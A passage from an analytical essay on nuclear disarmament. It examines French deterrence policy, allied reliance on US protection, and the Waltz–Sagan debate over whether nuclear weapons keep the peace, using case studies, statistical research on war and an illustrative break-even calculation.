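In a longer article, *Nuclear Deterrence and Disarmament*, Tertrais explained the reasoning. He wrote that most French leaders and analysts thought a major new threat to Europe could emerge within 15 to 20 years, most likely from Russia or, more hypothetically, from China. They also worried that a regional power might threaten to strike French territory to stop France from intervening abroad. In their view, since France already had nuclear weapons, it might as well keep them as long as it could afford them. Tertrais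 put the cost at about a tenth of the defence budget.

This argument also assumes that France could not rebuild its deterrent in time once a threat appeared. Sarkozy came close to stating this when he told the Cherbourg workers that their skills had taken decades to learn, and that some of France's partners had struggled to recover such skills after neglecting them. If a hostile power can emerge in fifteen years and a submarine force takes longer than that to build, a country that starts building only when the threat appears will not be ready in time.

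The premise about surprise has held up well. When Tertrais wrote, his main evidence about Russia was its invasion of Georgia and its retreat from treaties on conventional forces and missiles. Russia then annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both within the period French planners had in mind. Anyone who thought the planners too cautious in 2009 has reason to reconsider, although the invasions do not show that French weapons prevented anything.

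The insurance argument also never requires a state to disarm, because a government can sometimes establish that a known threat has gone but can't establish that an unforeseen one will never appear. Nuclear weapons also differ from ordinary insurance. A fire policy doesn't normally make a fire more likely, whereas a nuclear arsenal brings some risk of accident, miscalculation and war. A fair assessment would count that risk as well as the money spent. Perkovich and colleagues think it is asking too much to expect deterrence to work without fail for another eighty years.

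Other countries could reason the same way. Poland and South Korea face more obvious dangers than France. A French official can reply that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises France as a nuclear state and that the other two promised to stay non-nuclear, but this legal distinction does not make Poland or South Korea safer. Ritchie and Pelopidas (2015), in *European Nuclear Nationalism*, suggest that a government that wants the bomb may follow the example of France, which sought nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s partly to escape dependence on a superpower.

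A working group of the French Senate conceded in 2012 that if France were designing its armed forces from scratch, it would very likely not see a need for a nuclear force with both submarines and aircraft. This is compatible with Tertrais's version of the argument, which is for keeping weapons that France has already paid for. But it shows how much the conclusion depends on which forces a country already has.

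Journé doubts that security is the whole motive. She collects official statements that describe nuclear weapons as a mark of France's international standing, which are hard to reconcile with Sarkozy's denial that France keeps them for status. If status is a large part of the motive, a safer world would not be enough to make France disarm.

### Does Article VI make nuclear disarmament wait?

General and complete disarmament is the old diplomatic goal that states give up their armies as well as their nuclear weapons, keeping only the forces they need for internal order and UN peacekeeping. Tertrais says that France reads Article VI very strictly and treats this goal as inseparable from nuclear disarmament.

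French leaders had long made this connection, some more strictly than others. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle said that France would need the means to defend itself for as long as others had the means to destroy it. In 1998 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin said that nuclear weapons would remain necessary until general and complete disarmament, which would require almost every army in the world to disband. In 2000 President Jacques Chirac said that France would keep its protection as long as risks persisted and the world had not achieved general, verified disarmament, "which does not concern nuclear weapons alone". De Gaulle's condition is the easiest to meet, because a neighbour can have an army without being able to destroy France.

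Jospin's reading of the treaty is weak because Article VI does not say whether nuclear or general disarmament must come first. States have banned chemical and biological weapons without waiting for general disarmament, and France counts its part in that work as compliance with Article VI. France has also halved its nuclear arsenal while the world remained heavily armed. French practice therefore suggests that partial nuclear disarmament can proceed without general disarmament, and that only the final step to abolition has to wait for it.

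A better argument for delaying the last step, and one that does not depend on the treaty, is that the states with the largest armies and air forces would gain if nuclear weapons disappeared and conventional forces stayed as they are. Perkovich and colleagues, who favour abolition, accept this and write that non-nuclear threats are now the biggest obstacle to abolition. Pakistan fears India's larger economy and army, and Russian leaders believe that the West wants to weaken or break up their country. Neither country would feel safe just because its rival had dismantled its warheads. This supports demanding limits on the conventional forces that particular states fear, which is much less than demanding general and complete disarmament.

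The French Senate's foreign affairs and defence committee took a more practical line in March 2010. *Désarmement, non-prolifération nucléaires, sécurité de la France* (Chevenement 2010) places nuclear disarmament within general disarmament, but it treats both as gradual and concentrates on what governments could do at the time. It notes that the United States and Russia had about 22,400 weapons between them and all the other nuclear states about 1,100. It therefore argues that Washington and Moscow should each come down to a few hundred weapons, including reserves and short-range weapons, before anyone asks France to bring its own arsenal into negotiations. This is more specific than the presidents' description of a safer world, which gave no number, though the report did not bind the government.

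### Deeds, declarations and the credible deterrent

French officials liked to contrast France's record with other countries' speeches. Sarkozy said that France acted instead of making promises it did not keep. Tertrais added that talk of abolition could backfire diplomatically if no action followed, because it would frustrate the countries that had believed it. The failure of every review conference since 2010 lends this some support.

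Journé is less impressed by the French record. She welcomes the reductions and says France is the only country to have irreversibly dismantled its test site, but she argues that none of the measures changed what the weapons were for. France stopped testing once its weapons designers believed that computer simulation and laboratory experiments could replace explosions. It closed its production plants when it had enough material for the foreseeable future, and retired its short-range missiles once using them had become inconceivable. She also notes that the 2008 cut came when defence budgets were tight, although Tertrais says it resulted mainly from a new assessment of what deterrence required.

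Both accounts can be true. Destroying a test site makes it harder to resume testing, whatever the country's reasons, and other governments can see that. But if France gave up only what it no longer needed, its record is little evidence of whether it would give up something it did need. Journé also observes that France made its reductions unilaterally and refuses to accept multilateral limits on its forces. That is hard to reconcile with a policy of reciprocity, because France asks others to respond to its steps without promising any in return. Tertrais confirms that other states could carry out Sarkozy's entire plan without giving France a reason to make further cuts.

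Tertrais's most original objection is that a country cannot move effectively towards abolition and maintain a credible deterrent at the same time. Obama had promised in Prague to do both. Tertrais argued that to really commit itself to abolition, the United States would have to run down its weapons laboratories and factories and stop modernising its forces, which would make allies and adversaries doubt the weapons that remained. He considered warhead numbers a lesser difficulty, since the United States could probably manage with hundreds instead of thousands.

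He is right that these steps conflict, but a government can take them at different times. It can fund its laboratories while it has 1,000 warheads and start closing them when it is about to have none, which is roughly what the four American statesmen proposed. The conflict arises near the end, when a state must decide whether to replace its last submarines, which may serve for decades. Britain faced that decision early. Its foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said in June 2007 that she wanted the country to be a "disarmament laboratory", only months after the government had set out its case for replacing the Trident missile submarines. Mohamed ElBaradei, who then led the International Atomic Energy Agency, complained that Britain could not modernise Trident and tell everyone else that they would not need nuclear weapons in future. Ritchie and Pelopidas think that France has had less trouble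 of this kind because it never promised as much.

### When would France disarm?

In *Nuclear Deterrence and Disarmament*, Tertrais considers four ways in which France might give up its weapons.

He doubts that another country's example could lead France to disarm. If Britain disarmed, France would become the only nuclear power in Western Europe, and would probably feel a new responsibility and enjoy a new status. If the United States disarmed, French officials would say that they care about their adversaries' forces, not their allies'.

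France might also decide to disarm on its own, but Russia would first have to become fully democratic and share the West's basic values and policies. Proliferation would have to be declining overall and no longer a danger in the Middle East and North Africa, and countries there would have to stop developing medium- and long-range missiles. The deterrent would then no longer be worth its cost, even if some threats remained.

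Tertrais thinks France would set more conditions for an American-led move to zero. It would probably want the test ban and a fissile material treaty in force first. It would also expect a verified end to proliferation, the participation of every nuclear-capable state, and full observance of the treaties on conventional forces in Europe and on chemical and biological weapons. It might also want a NATO missile defence. Russia would need to become more democratic and get on better with its neighbours, and the region from Morocco to Pakistan would need to be politically stable.

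If Russia and China joined the American initiative, however, France would find it much harder to refuse. China's participation would put pressure on India to disarm, which would in turn put pressure on Pakistan. Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden would press France to follow. Tertrais expects that France would find the political pressure hard to resist, but would keep its arsenal for several more years while it waited for the largest powers to make real cuts and for proof that verification worked.

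In this last scenario, France would give way mainly because its partners insisted, before anyone had stabilised the Middle East or made Russia a democracy. Some of the conditions on the long list therefore look like a negotiating position as well as a judgment about what French security requires. But the pressure from partners that Tertrais described in 2009 has weakened. Perkovich and colleagues report that German politicians, including the Greens, have stopped talking about disarmament since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

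Tertrais also considers a scenario in which France disarms by itself and concludes that, paradoxically, France might find this easier if the United States kept some nuclear weapons. The American guarantee to Europe would then remain as a last line of defence if the world suddenly became more dangerous. If the United States disarmed unilaterally, French disarmament might become impossible. Relying on the American guarantee is odd for France, which built its own bomb because it did not believe that the United States would risk a nuclear attack to defend Europe. But a guarantee that is too doubtful to rely on against a hostile superpower may be good enough as a reserve against an unlikely return to a more dangerous world.

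The paradox is sound for France, but it can't apply to every state. If each state will give up its weapons only while a friendly power keeps some, the last armed state has no one to protect it. Tertrais has described how the world might get from nine nuclear states to three or four. Going from there to none would require the great powers to disarm together, each without a guarantor.

### Allies under the American umbrella

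James Schlesinger made a similar argument from the guarantor's side. Like Senator Kyl, he held that some countries under American protection might build their own nuclear weapons if they lost it. The 2009 commission he led with William Perry shared this concern. It also found that the conditions for abolishing nuclear weapons did not exist, and that creating them would require a fundamental change in world politics. Perry could agree and remain an abolitionist, since he had never said the conditions already existed.

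Schlesinger reversed the linkage claim, arguing that American disarmament might cause proliferation among America's friends. Several of them have advanced industries and could build a bomb sooner than Iran or Libya could.

History supports the premise that American protection has kept allies from building nuclear weapons. Perkovich and colleagues write that Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in large part because the United States extended nuclear deterrence to them. The Soviet Union had greatly feared a West German bomb, and the treaty could be completed in 1968 once the American umbrella covered West Germany and it was clear that Bonn would not have its own weapons. France and Britain are the exceptions. Ritchie and Pelopidas write that French and British leaders never thought an American pledge could substitute for independent forces. This fits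 Schlesinger's argument, since it shows that capable allies may build their own weapons when a guarantee does not satisfy them, but it also shows that a guarantee does not always prevent them from doing so.

Schlesinger's argument is a good reason for the United States not to disarm while Russia, China and North Korea keep their weapons, but the four statesmen and Global Zero did not propose that. If every state disarmed, Japan would lose the American nuclear umbrella but would no longer face Chinese and North Korean nuclear weapons. It would still face their conventional forces and the possibility that they had hidden a few weapons or could rebuild them. Perkovich and colleagues ask how Estonians would feel about relying on a non-nuclear NATO for protection from Russia. An abolitionist can answer that NATO is richer and stronger than Russia, as Perkovich once told Senator Kyl. But Estonia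 is small and next door to Russia, and American reinforcements might arrive too late. The alliance objection to universal disarmament therefore depends on local military balances, and is more serious for Estonia than for Germany or Australia.

The objection also applies to the years before arsenals reach zero. Allies would see the American arsenal shrink long before they could be sure that everyone else's was shrinking too. An ally that lost confidence halfway might start its own nuclear programme and stop disarmament altogether. This gives abolitionists a reason to bring allies into the negotiations early and to reduce the threats to them as the arsenals shrink.

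Allies can lose confidence in US protection even while the United States keeps thousands of warheads. Perkovich and colleagues doubt that this protection will last, because Russia and China have become more threatening and Donald Trump and his supporters have raised questions about whether Americans would run nuclear risks for others. They list South Korea and Saudi Arabia as the countries now most likely to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

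These doubts have also changed the French debate. In 2008 Sarkozy offered to discuss the role of French deterrence with any willing European partner. Two years later Chevenement wrote in his report that only a major upheaval, such as America withdrawing its guarantee, could change the national purpose of the French deterrent, and he called such an upheaval inconceivable at the time. Since then Emmanuel Macron has unveiled a new nuclear doctrine, and a Carnegie Endowment discussion has considered whether its changes are enough to reassure France's European partners. French officials once had to explain to supporters of abolition why they were keeping their weapons, but their neighbours now ask how much protection those weapons could give them.

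### Can the conditions ever be met?

Critics of the French position suspect that its conditions for disarmament are meant to postpone it forever. Ritchie and Pelopidas observe that the French and British governments both aim to create the conditions for nuclear disarmament, not to disarm. They argue that France's final goal is a safer world rather than one without nuclear weapons, and that in the official view a safer world depends on nuclear deterrence for as long as the future is uncertain. Since the future is always uncertain, there is no obvious point at which France would have to disarm.

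They also think that the French debate is too narrow to test these assumptions. The main parties have agreed on deterrence since the late 1970s, and official circles exclude the critics, who include pacifists, environmentalists and some soldiers. The remaining debate is mostly about how to make deterrence work, for example whether France needs aircraft as well as submarines. Journé adds that France modernises its weapons in relative secrecy and that Parliament has never publicly debated the changes in doctrine since the 1990s. Few people have had to defend French policy against an informed opponent, so the broad agreement officials cite is weak evidence that the policy is right, though this doesn't show that it is wrong.

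Four senior figures tried to start that debate in October 2009. Alain Juppé and Michel Rocard, former prime ministers from the right and the left, wrote in *Le Monde* with Alain Richard, a former defence minister, and Bernard Norlain, a retired air force general. They wanted France to commit to the Global Zero process, and their title called worldwide nuclear disarmament the only answer to anarchic proliferation, which was the linkage claim Errera had rejected ten months earlier. According to Journé, the article led to no debate, and a leading defence journalist promptly wrote that it had little chance of changing anything. Juppé and Richard later avoided the subject, but Norlain kept campaigning. Hervé Morin, who had been Sarkozy's defence minister at the time of the Cherbourg speech, became a vocal participant after leaving office.

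French officials have an answer to the charge of permanent delay. Sarkozy said that when international security improves, France acts accordingly, as it did after the Cold War. France did cut its arsenal by half and scrap a class of missiles, so its conditions were not entirely a pretext. Since a partial improvement in security brought partial disarmament, a larger improvement could plausibly bring more.

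The harder problem is that nuclear weapons are part of the insecurity that has to end before disarmament. Russia's missiles give France a reason to keep its own, and French, British and American missiles give Russia the same reason. If every government waits for the others to become less threatening, none will disarm, even if all sincerely want to. France recognises this when it calls for reciprocity in smaller steps, but reciprocity doesn't solve the problem at the last step, which requires a general improvement in world politics that no single government can bring about.

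In their 2025 study, Perkovich and colleagues share the French emphasis on politics and do not think abolition is possible in present conditions. They write that leaders will need settled borders, an end to disputes over populations, and monitored limits on military forces before they dismantle their last weapons. These conditions are about as demanding as the ones Tertrais listed. But Perkovich and colleagues deny that politics has to improve before governments can do anything about weapons. They argue that restraint and better relations reinforce each other, so governments can start with either.

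The study recommends what it calls stabilized competition. The rivals would accept that each can destroy the other, stop planning first strikes against each other's nuclear forces, and limit the missile defences that make such strikes more tempting. They would reserve nuclear weapons for targets that nothing else could destroy, reduce the risk of accidental escalation, and write down their restraints in a form that each could check. Over time they would get rid of weapons beyond any reasonable need for deterrence. A government unsure of its rival's intentions could learn something about them by proposing such limits and seeing whether the rival would negotiate.

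US-Soviet relations in the 1980s and 1990s give this approach some support. Arms agreements gave leaders on both sides a reason to keep talking, and political trust and arms cuts grew together. But both followed a change of leadership in Moscow. Perkovich and colleagues admit that they do not know whether restraint by one side encourages restraint by the other or invites it to seek an advantage. They note that China kept a small arsenal for decades, and its leaders may have concluded that this only encouraged the United States to hold on to its superiority.

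Even if stabilized competition worked, it would not bring states all the way to zero nuclear weapons. According to the study, leaders are very unlikely to risk their careers on complete disarmament until international law can be reliably enforced against the most powerful states. Those states do not accept such enforcement, and their nuclear weapons help them resist it, even though it might one day make disarmament safe.

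## Waltz: do nuclear weapons keep the peace?

French officials wanted peace to come before abolition. If Kenneth Waltz was right that the weapons themselves kept the peace, better politics would never make abolition safe, because abolition would undo the improvement. He made the case in The National Interest in 2010, in an exchange with Scott Sagan. It has four steps:

1. Great powers fought each other again and again until August 1945. Since then, no two states with nuclear weapons have fought one another.
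2. The weapons explain this. In a conventional war leaders worry about winning or losing, but in a nuclear war they worry about surviving. That makes them cautious, whatever their character and however unstable their governments.
3. Conventional deterrence can't do the same job, because it has repeatedly failed. European states went to war in 1939 with the horrors of the First World War fresh in their minds.
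4. Abolition would therefore remove the cause of the peace and "make the world safe for the fighting of World War III".

Waltz acknowledged that wars continued in the nuclear age, and counted six American invasions of poor and weak states in the twenty years from 1983, ending with Iraq. He also wrote that countries with nuclear weapons "do not launch major conventional attacks on other countries, let alone nuclear ones", but his own example of Iraq contradicts this. His case against abolishing nuclear weapons depends only on the narrower claim that they prevent wars between the states that have them.

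The second step also doesn't depend on destruction being certain. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review in The National Interest of the book Waltz wrote with Sagan, quotes him as saying that a mere possibility of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. He was therefore content with a small arsenal, provided it could survive an attack.

### A claim that critics of zero can do without

Waltz also believed that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was "more to be welcomed than feared". Critics of abolition can disagree with him on this, as Brown, Deutch and Schlesinger did. Someone can consistently think that a world with nine nuclear states is safer than one with none, and also safer than one with thirty.

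Waltz welcomed new nuclear states because he believed that the bomb makes any leader cautious. Someone who opposes an Iranian bomb because Iran's leaders might be reckless rejects that premise, and can only argue that the leaders who already have the bomb are cautious enough. Those leaders include Kim Jong Un, and nobody knows who will govern the United States or Russia in thirty years.

In *Waltz Responds*, Waltz pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread slowly. In 1963 John F. Kennedy speculated that fifteen to twenty countries might be able to deploy them by 1975. The number of nuclear states peaked at ten, when some Soviet successor states inherited warheads, then fell to seven, and stood at nine when Waltz was writing. He thought most countries felt secure enough without the bomb. The slow spread is a fair answer to predictions of a rush of new nuclear states, but it also means that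 his optimism about new owners is based on very few cases.

### Hitler and the terrorists

Sagan, in *Sagan Responds*, complained that Waltz left politics out of his explanation of war. He wrote that war came in 1939 because an expansionist leader who did not fear the consequences attacked his neighbours, not because Europe stumbled into it. This objection affects two steps in Waltz's argument. First, the threat of ruin will not make a leader cautious if he does not mind ruin. Second, if Hitler's aims caused the war, the failure of conventional deterrence in 1939 is weaker evidence about states whose leaders have more ordinary aims.

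Sagan then conceded that he would want the United States to keep a nuclear arsenal if it faced an aggressive leader like Hitler, but he saw no such threat in Russia or China. Sagan himself described Hitler as unafraid of war, so it is hard to see why an arsenal would deter him. Sagan's judgment about Russia has also looked much weaker since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, even to people who find the comparison with Hitler excessive.

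Sagan also noticed that the word "terrorism" does not appear in Waltz's essay. Jihadists, left-wing radicals and apocalyptic cults had all tried to get nuclear weapons, he wrote, and more nuclear states would give such groups more chances. Waltz replied that terrorists can't tear a society apart or occupy territory, and that we should be relieved to have weak enemies instead of strong ones. He gave the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed about three thousand people. That does not answer Sagan, who was worried about a group with a nuclear bomb. However, Sagan's point is mainly an argument against welcoming new nuclear states, and less against keeping a few well-guarded arsenals.

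### Kargil and May 2025

Sagan's most direct reply was that Waltz had his facts wrong. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, Pakistan secretly sent soldiers across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, into the mountains around Kargil. India drove them out in fighting that killed more than a thousand soldiers. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) note in *No paradox here?* that Kargil reaches the standard threshold for a war of 1,000 battle deaths. Waltz had written only that the two countries "continued for a time to spill blood" over Kashmir after their tests, and he did not mention Kargil in his rejoinder.

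India and Pakistan fought again in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and on 7 May fired missiles at sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two countries exchanged missiles, drones and artillery fire, and their air forces fought a large battle, before a ceasefire on 10 May. Neither government acknowledged more than several dozen deaths on its own side. Each claimed to have killed more than the other admitted, but even by those counts the total was well below 1,000.

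Whether these episodes refute Waltz depends on what counts as a war. Sagan needs to define war by the number of deaths, which makes Kargil a war between nuclear states but excludes May 2025. Waltz needs to define it as a major assault on a state's core interests. By that definition Kargil was not a war, because the fighting stayed in one strip of mountains and Indian troops did not cross the Line of Control. May 2025 is harder to exclude, even though far fewer people died, because India struck air bases and other targets deep inside Pakistan. A defender of Waltz could reply that no army invaded and that the fighting ended within days.

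Nuclear states had also fought one another before Kargil, in the everyday sense of "fought". Soviet pilots secretly fought American pilots in the Korean War, and Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969. But no two nuclear states have fought a major war, and Waltz's conclusion depends only on this weaker claim, because he was warning about a third world war.

### Does the bomb make leaders cautious?

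Kargil is a bigger problem for Waltz's second step. Sagan argues that the war happened because Pakistan had the bomb, which its generals thought would let them safely take Indian territory. Strategists call the general idea the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, a smaller war becomes safer to start.

The political scientist Robert Powell built a formal model that reaches a similar result by different reasoning. As Bailo and Goldsmith summarise it, a nuclear-armed challenger decides how much conventional force to use. More force improves its chance of winning if the war stays limited, but also raises the chance that the war turns nuclear. The defender faces the same trade-off when it responds. India, for example, has a stronger army than Pakistan but can't safely use all of it, so Pakistan can attempt a small operation that Indian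 superiority would otherwise have deterred. Leaders in this model are cautious, much as Waltz said, and a bold rival takes advantage of their caution.

Scholars disagree about whether Pakistan's nuclear weapons restrained India in the 1999 Kargil war. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, finds nuclear deterrence the most compelling explanation. The political scientist Paul Kapur quotes V.P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, as saying that India stayed on its side of the Line of Control mainly to win international support. Kapur's colleague Sumit Ganguly doubts this, because the Indian public was angry and an election was coming. He thinks India was restrained mainly by fear of Pakistan's arsenal, but admits that he is inferring this without incontrovertible public statements. Bailo and Goldsmith compare the two accounts and think the available evidence is insufficient to choose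 between them.

Sagan's claim that the bomb encouraged Pakistan is no easier to prove. To test the paradox, Bailo and Goldsmith combined the records of other pairs of states to estimate how much conflict each nuclear pair would have had without the bomb. They then compared the estimates with what happened between India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. Only one of the three cases fitted the expectation that nuclear weapons increase conventional conflict.

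A deeper objection, from a review of the Sagan-Waltz book, is that many wars begin because each side expects the other to back down, whereas Waltz imagines an attacker who considers starting a war and decides not to. In 1939 Hitler was trying to make Britain yield over Poland, and Britain hoped he would yield. If both had owned nuclear weapons, each might have been more confident that the other would give way. Fear of nuclear war then gives an advantage to whoever is more willing to risk one, so leaders have a reason to build a reputation for recklessness.

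The Cold War gives this objection some support. In October 1962 American officials accepted a confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba that, as secretary of state Dean Rusk said at the time, could well lead to general war. The reviewer thinks the United States would probably have invaded Cuba at the end of the month without a settlement, even though it believed some of the missiles would be ready to fire. Soviet foreign policy also hardened soon after the first Soviet test in 1949. But Waltz could cite China, which both superpowers thought of attacking before it could build a bomb. Chinese foreign policy arguably became less ambitious after it got the bomb, according to the political science website Good Authority. Waltz's claim that every new nuclear state had behaved exactly like the old ones is too strong, since some became bolder and others calmer.

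### What the statistics can show

Writers can usually find cases that suit their argument, so several political scientists have looked at all pairs of states together. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) compared pairs in which both states, one state or neither had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war were much lower, although these pairs took more risks in minor disputes. When only one had them, disputes and wars were both more likely.

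Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, checked this result. Rauchhaus's estimate implied that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2013) had earlier reported reproducing his results from his data and code and finding a computational error that exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million. With methods they considered more appropriate, nuclear pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars than other pairs, and neither more nor less prone to minor conflict. Bell and Miller also pointed out that nuclear states have other reasons not to fight each other, because conventional war between great powers is very damaging and most nuclear states are far apart.

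A finding that nuclear pairs are "not significantly less likely" to go to war doesn't show that they are equally likely to, because the data include too few nuclear pairs to tell. Bailo and Goldsmith's data for 1954 to 2010 contain about 566,000 pair-years, each being one pair of states observed for one year. Both states had nuclear weapons in only 1,115 of them. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) finds that a new interstate war has begun every 1.91 years on average since 1823, which would mean about thirty wars between 1954 and 2010. Suppose that each war set five pairs of states against each other, making 150 clashes in total. If nuclear weapons made no difference and wars fell on pairs at random, we would roughly expect 0.3 of those clashes to be between nuclear states. A record of no wars, or one, between such states is therefore unsurprising even if nuclear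 weapons have no effect.

The calculation is unfair to Waltz in one respect, because the United States and the Soviet Union were far more likely to fight than a random pair of countries, though nobody knows by how much. Bailo and Goldsmith make the same objection to both Rauchhaus and Bell and Miller, whose comparison group consists mostly of pairs with no reason to fight. We can't learn from a pair like Botswana and Costa Rica what India and Pakistan would have done without the bomb.

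Studies of narrower questions partly support Waltz. In *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) examined all international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states held back from violent aggression, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Bell and Miller concede that the weapons may deter wars of conquest. They also found that pairs of states had more minor conflict when only one had nuclear weapons, apparently because states with the bomb take on new interests and opponents. *Does the bomb really embolden?*, a reanalysis of their data, reports that this effect is less robust than they claimed.

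Peace between nuclear states may also move their wars elsewhere. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, found that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely than other pairs to engage in indirect conflict, in which a state fights its rival through a third party. Waltz accepted that violence continued on what he called the periphery of international politics. A full account of how nuclear weapons affect peace would have to count the people killed in that violence.

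### Is the long peace unusual?

Historians often call the period since 1945 the long peace. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, asked whether the period has been peaceful enough to need an explanation. He used the Correlates of War data, a standard list of 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. Battle deaths in these wars range from 1,000, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War.

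Clauset called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, with at least 26,625. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, and only five between 1940 and 2003. Even a drop this large could be chance, because the sizes of wars roughly follow a power law, a distribution in which most values are small and a few are enormous, and such data naturally contain long quiet stretches.

Clauset simulated many alternative histories to see how long the post-war peace would have to last before it suggested that large wars had become less likely. He kept the years in which the 95 wars in his data began but gave each war a size drawn at random from the recorded sizes, so the chance of a large war never changed. About 62 per cent of these histories contained a period at least as long as 1940 to 2003 with no more than five large wars. About 11 per cent contained a burst of violence like that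 of 1914 to 1939. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018), Clauset compared the problem to asking how long a run of few heads must last before we suspect the coin. He estimated that the post-war pattern would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

The test has little power because there have been so few large wars, and Clauset says he can rule out a dramatic change after 1945 but not a smaller one. He also treats the whole world as one system, so the large wars he counts include the Vietnam War, whereas Waltz's claim is about wars between nuclear states. But Clauset's result does undermine the common inference that so many years without a world war must have had a special cause.

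Other statisticians disagree with him about the same list of wars. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled wars of all sizes, not just the largest, and found that the pattern most likely changed in 1950. Nygård told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that wars since the Korean War had killed a quarter as many people as those before it. Hjort added that the change might have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, used a different method and also found changes, with 1950 among the likely dates.

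If war did become less deadly around 1950, nuclear weapons are only one possible explanation. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, which fits Waltz's argument, but NATO was founded the same year, and leaders still remembered the Second World War.

### Mueller's alternative

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the great powers would have avoided a third world war even without nuclear weapons. In his view, their leaders remembered the destruction of the second, both superpowers were fairly content with what they had gained from it, and each knew that a conventional war could grow into another catastrophe. He compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to jumping from a fifth-floor one, which is less bad but still something hardly anyone wants to do.

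Waltz's third step is a reply to this, since the memory of the First World War did not prevent the second. Mueller gave much the same answer as Sagan, that the war in Europe depended on Hitler. The matter is hard to settle from history, because Cold War Europe had both kinds of deterrence at once. As *Conflicts that leave something to chance* points out, NATO and the Warsaw Pact each spent enormous sums every year preparing for a conventional attack by the other.

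The war in Ukraine since 2022 is evidence against the broadest version of Mueller's view, because a major power has again chosen a large conventional war. NATO has armed Ukraine but kept its own troops out of the fighting, and Western leaders have said this is partly to avoid a nuclear war with Russia. Waltz would have expected that restraint. But Russia's arsenal may also have made the invasion easier by discouraging others from intervening.

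Mueller's argument helps abolitionists less than they might hope. If war between great powers is obsolete, giving up nuclear weapons would do little harm, but keeping them would not be very dangerous either, apart from the risk of accidents.

### Luck

Waltz counted the Cuban missile crisis as a case in which nuclear weapons made leaders cautious. Benoît Pelopidas argues in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) that scholars are overconfident about how well leaders controlled such crises, and that some near-misses ended well because of luck.

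On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine near Cuba to the surface. According to one member of the crew, the captain, who was out of contact with Moscow, ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo for firing, and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, helped to calm him down. Waltz could say that Arkhipov was cautious because nuclear weapons make people cautious. But the Soviet navy had sent four submarines, and it was chance that Arkhipov was on this one. The Americans could not be cautious about the torpedo, because they did not know the submarine carried it.

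Caution does even less to prevent accidents. In January 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

Eighty years without a nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the risk had been 1 per cent in every year since 1945, the world would have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for eighty years. At 0.1 per cent, the chance would have been about 92 per cent. The record is consistent with both risks, although one is ten times the other.

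### A break-even calculation

Waltz may be right that abolition would make major war more likely, but abolition could still save lives overall if it prevented a terrible enough nuclear war. An example with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose that abolition raises the yearly chance of a major war by *w*, and that such a war kills 60 million people, about as many as the Second World War. The countries fighting it would still know how to build nuclear weapons. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that they rebuild and use them, killing another 300 million. Each war then causes 150 million expected deaths (60 million plus 30 per cent of 300 million), so abolition adds 150 million times *w* expected deaths from such wars each year.

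Now suppose a nuclear war between states that already have nuclear weapons would kill one billion people, and let *r* be the amount by which abolition reduces the yearly risk of such a war. Abolition then prevents an average of one billion times *r* deaths a year, so it saves lives on balance if *r* is greater than 0.15*w*.

Clauset's model gives a rough idea of scale. It implies a war as deadly as the Second World War about once every 161 years, or 0.62 per cent a year. If abolition doubled that rate, *w* would be 0.62 per cent, and abolition would save lives if it removed a nuclear risk of more than about 0.09 per cent a year, or one nuclear war in roughly 1,070 years. That is a low bar, but it moves a long way when the assumptions change:

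| Assumption | Expected deaths per major war after abolition | Deaths in a nuclear war between armed states | Abolition saves lives if *r* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 150 million | 1 billion | 0.15*w* |
| Rearmed states are 80% likely to use the weapons, killing 600 million | 540 million | 1 billion | 0.54*w* |
| Rearmed states are 10% likely to use them, killing 100 million | 70 million | 1 billion | 0.07*w* |
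| Armed states have small arsenals | 150 million | 400 million | 0.375*w* |
| Smoke from burning cities causes worldwide famine | 150 million | 5 billion | 0.03*w* |

The threshold rises to 1.35*w* if we combine the assumptions least favourable to abolition, and falls to 0.014*w*, nearly a hundred times lower, if we combine the most favourable ones.

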